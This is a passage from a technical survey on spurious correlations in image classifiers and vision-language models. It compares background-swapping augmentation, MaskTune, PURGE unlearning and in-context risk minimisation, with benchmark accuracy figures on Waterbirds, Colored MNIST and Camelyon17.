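Without the contrastive step, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%, below the 91.6% reported for group DRO with no generated images. Adding varied images was evidently not enough on this dataset, perhaps because a network can learn to handle each new background separately without learning to ignore backgrounds in general.

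### When the altered nuisance is not the one that shifts

All these methods require someone to identify the right nuisance variable. Swapping backgrounds does not remove the traces a scanner leaves on the object itself. On UrbanCars, removing one cue often led models to rely more on another.

Augmentation that varies the wrong features can reduce accuracy. *Automated Background Swapping* also tried heavy augmentation, which changes colours and blends or pastes together parts of different training images. This lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9% on Waterbirds with no mismatched birds in the training set, and from 89.1% to 31.6% on one test with generated pictures of dogs. The researchers suspect that the augmentation made the networks rely more on backgrounds. One possible reason is that altered colours and missing parts remove more information about the object than about the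 background.

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) point out that discarding the background doesn't help when the spurious cue lies on the object, as it can with faces in CelebA. Their method tries to avoid having to name the nuisance. It uses a heat map to find the pixels that contributed most to a trained network's answer, hides them, and trains the network for one more pass on the masked images, so that it has to find other evidence, whatever the first cue was.

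However, the method hides good evidence as readily as bad. If the network already recognised cows by their horns, the extra pass could teach it to use the grass. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues accept that some of the newly learned features may be spurious, but expect a model that uses more kinds of evidence to be more robust. They found that more than one pass made the network lose useful features.

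### What invariance costs

Colored MNIST is a simple example of how invariance can reduce accuracy. A rule that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time in every environment, while one that uses only the colour averages 85% in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. Ignoring colour therefore lowers accuracy by 10 points if conditions stay the same and raises it by 65 points if they change as they do in the test. The two rules are equally accurate when colour matches the label 75% of the time.

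Ignoring a nuisance variable reduces accuracy only slightly when the object evidence is strong. In the cow and camel example, accuracy on the training distribution fell by about 12 points, but it would fall by only about 1.5 with class means of ±2. People recognise most birds in Waterbirds easily, so good scores there are a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose in fog or on blurred X-rays. Performance can fall much further if training removes information that the task requires, as happened with the robots that learned to ignore colour.

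The same problem arises in vision-language models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces PURGE, which trains a model to stop reporting absent objects that the background suggests, while still reporting objects that are present. The researchers report that PURGE reduced false reports of objects on several benchmarks and maintained or improved overall performance in most settings.

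One version of PURGE trains on images that contain the object without its usual context and images that contain the context without the object, but leaves out images with both. In that training set, a desk is evidence against a keyboard, so the model could replace the old shortcut with its opposite. The researchers kept the omitted images for evaluation, and accuracy on those would show whether this had happened. The stated goal is to bring the probability of an object given the context alone close to zero, which is stricter than accuracy requires and would discard useful evidence in cases like the blurred keyboard.

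### Adapting to a new context

Gupta and colleagues argue that training for invariance discards too much information, and propose letting a model adapt to its environment. Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), trains a transformer on sequences of images, with each sequence drawn from a single environment. When labelling an image, the model can also use the earlier images in the sequence, but not their labels. After training, it receives unlabelled images from a new environment and can adjust its answers as they arrive.

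Unlabelled images can be informative because they show which animals and backgrounds occur together. If many of them clearly show cows on sand, then sand should count less as evidence against a cow when the next animal is hard to see. Sun and colleagues' correction for combinations of label and nuisance makes this adjustment explicitly.

The clearest result for ICRM is on handwriting, where each environment is a different writer.

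| Average accuracy in new environments | ERM | ICRM, no earlier images | ICRM, 100 earlier images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| Damaged small photographs | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% |

The gain on handwriting appeared only after the model had seen other characters. When Gupta and colleagues mixed writers within the training sequences, accuracy with 100 earlier images fell to 80.9%, so the model had probably been learning something about each writer's handwriting.

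On Camelyon17, the model did slightly better with no earlier images than with 100, so adaptation can't explain the improvement. This result conflicts with the researchers' theory, in which a model with no context should behave like ERM. They suggest that training on sequences produces better features. But scores at the new hospital vary widely even among ordinary models, so a large gain there is weak evidence for any method.

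Adaptation can also go wrong. TENT, an earlier method that adjusts a model to give more confident answers on new images, raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 67.9% to 89.4% but lowered it on the damaged photographs from 31.7% to about 2%. Making a model more confident helps only if its answers are already mostly right. Gupta and colleagues warn that ICRM could adapt to a spurious cue that happens to be highly predictive in the new environment. A model at a new hospital might learn to use that hospital's tokens, and would then fail again when the hospital changed them.
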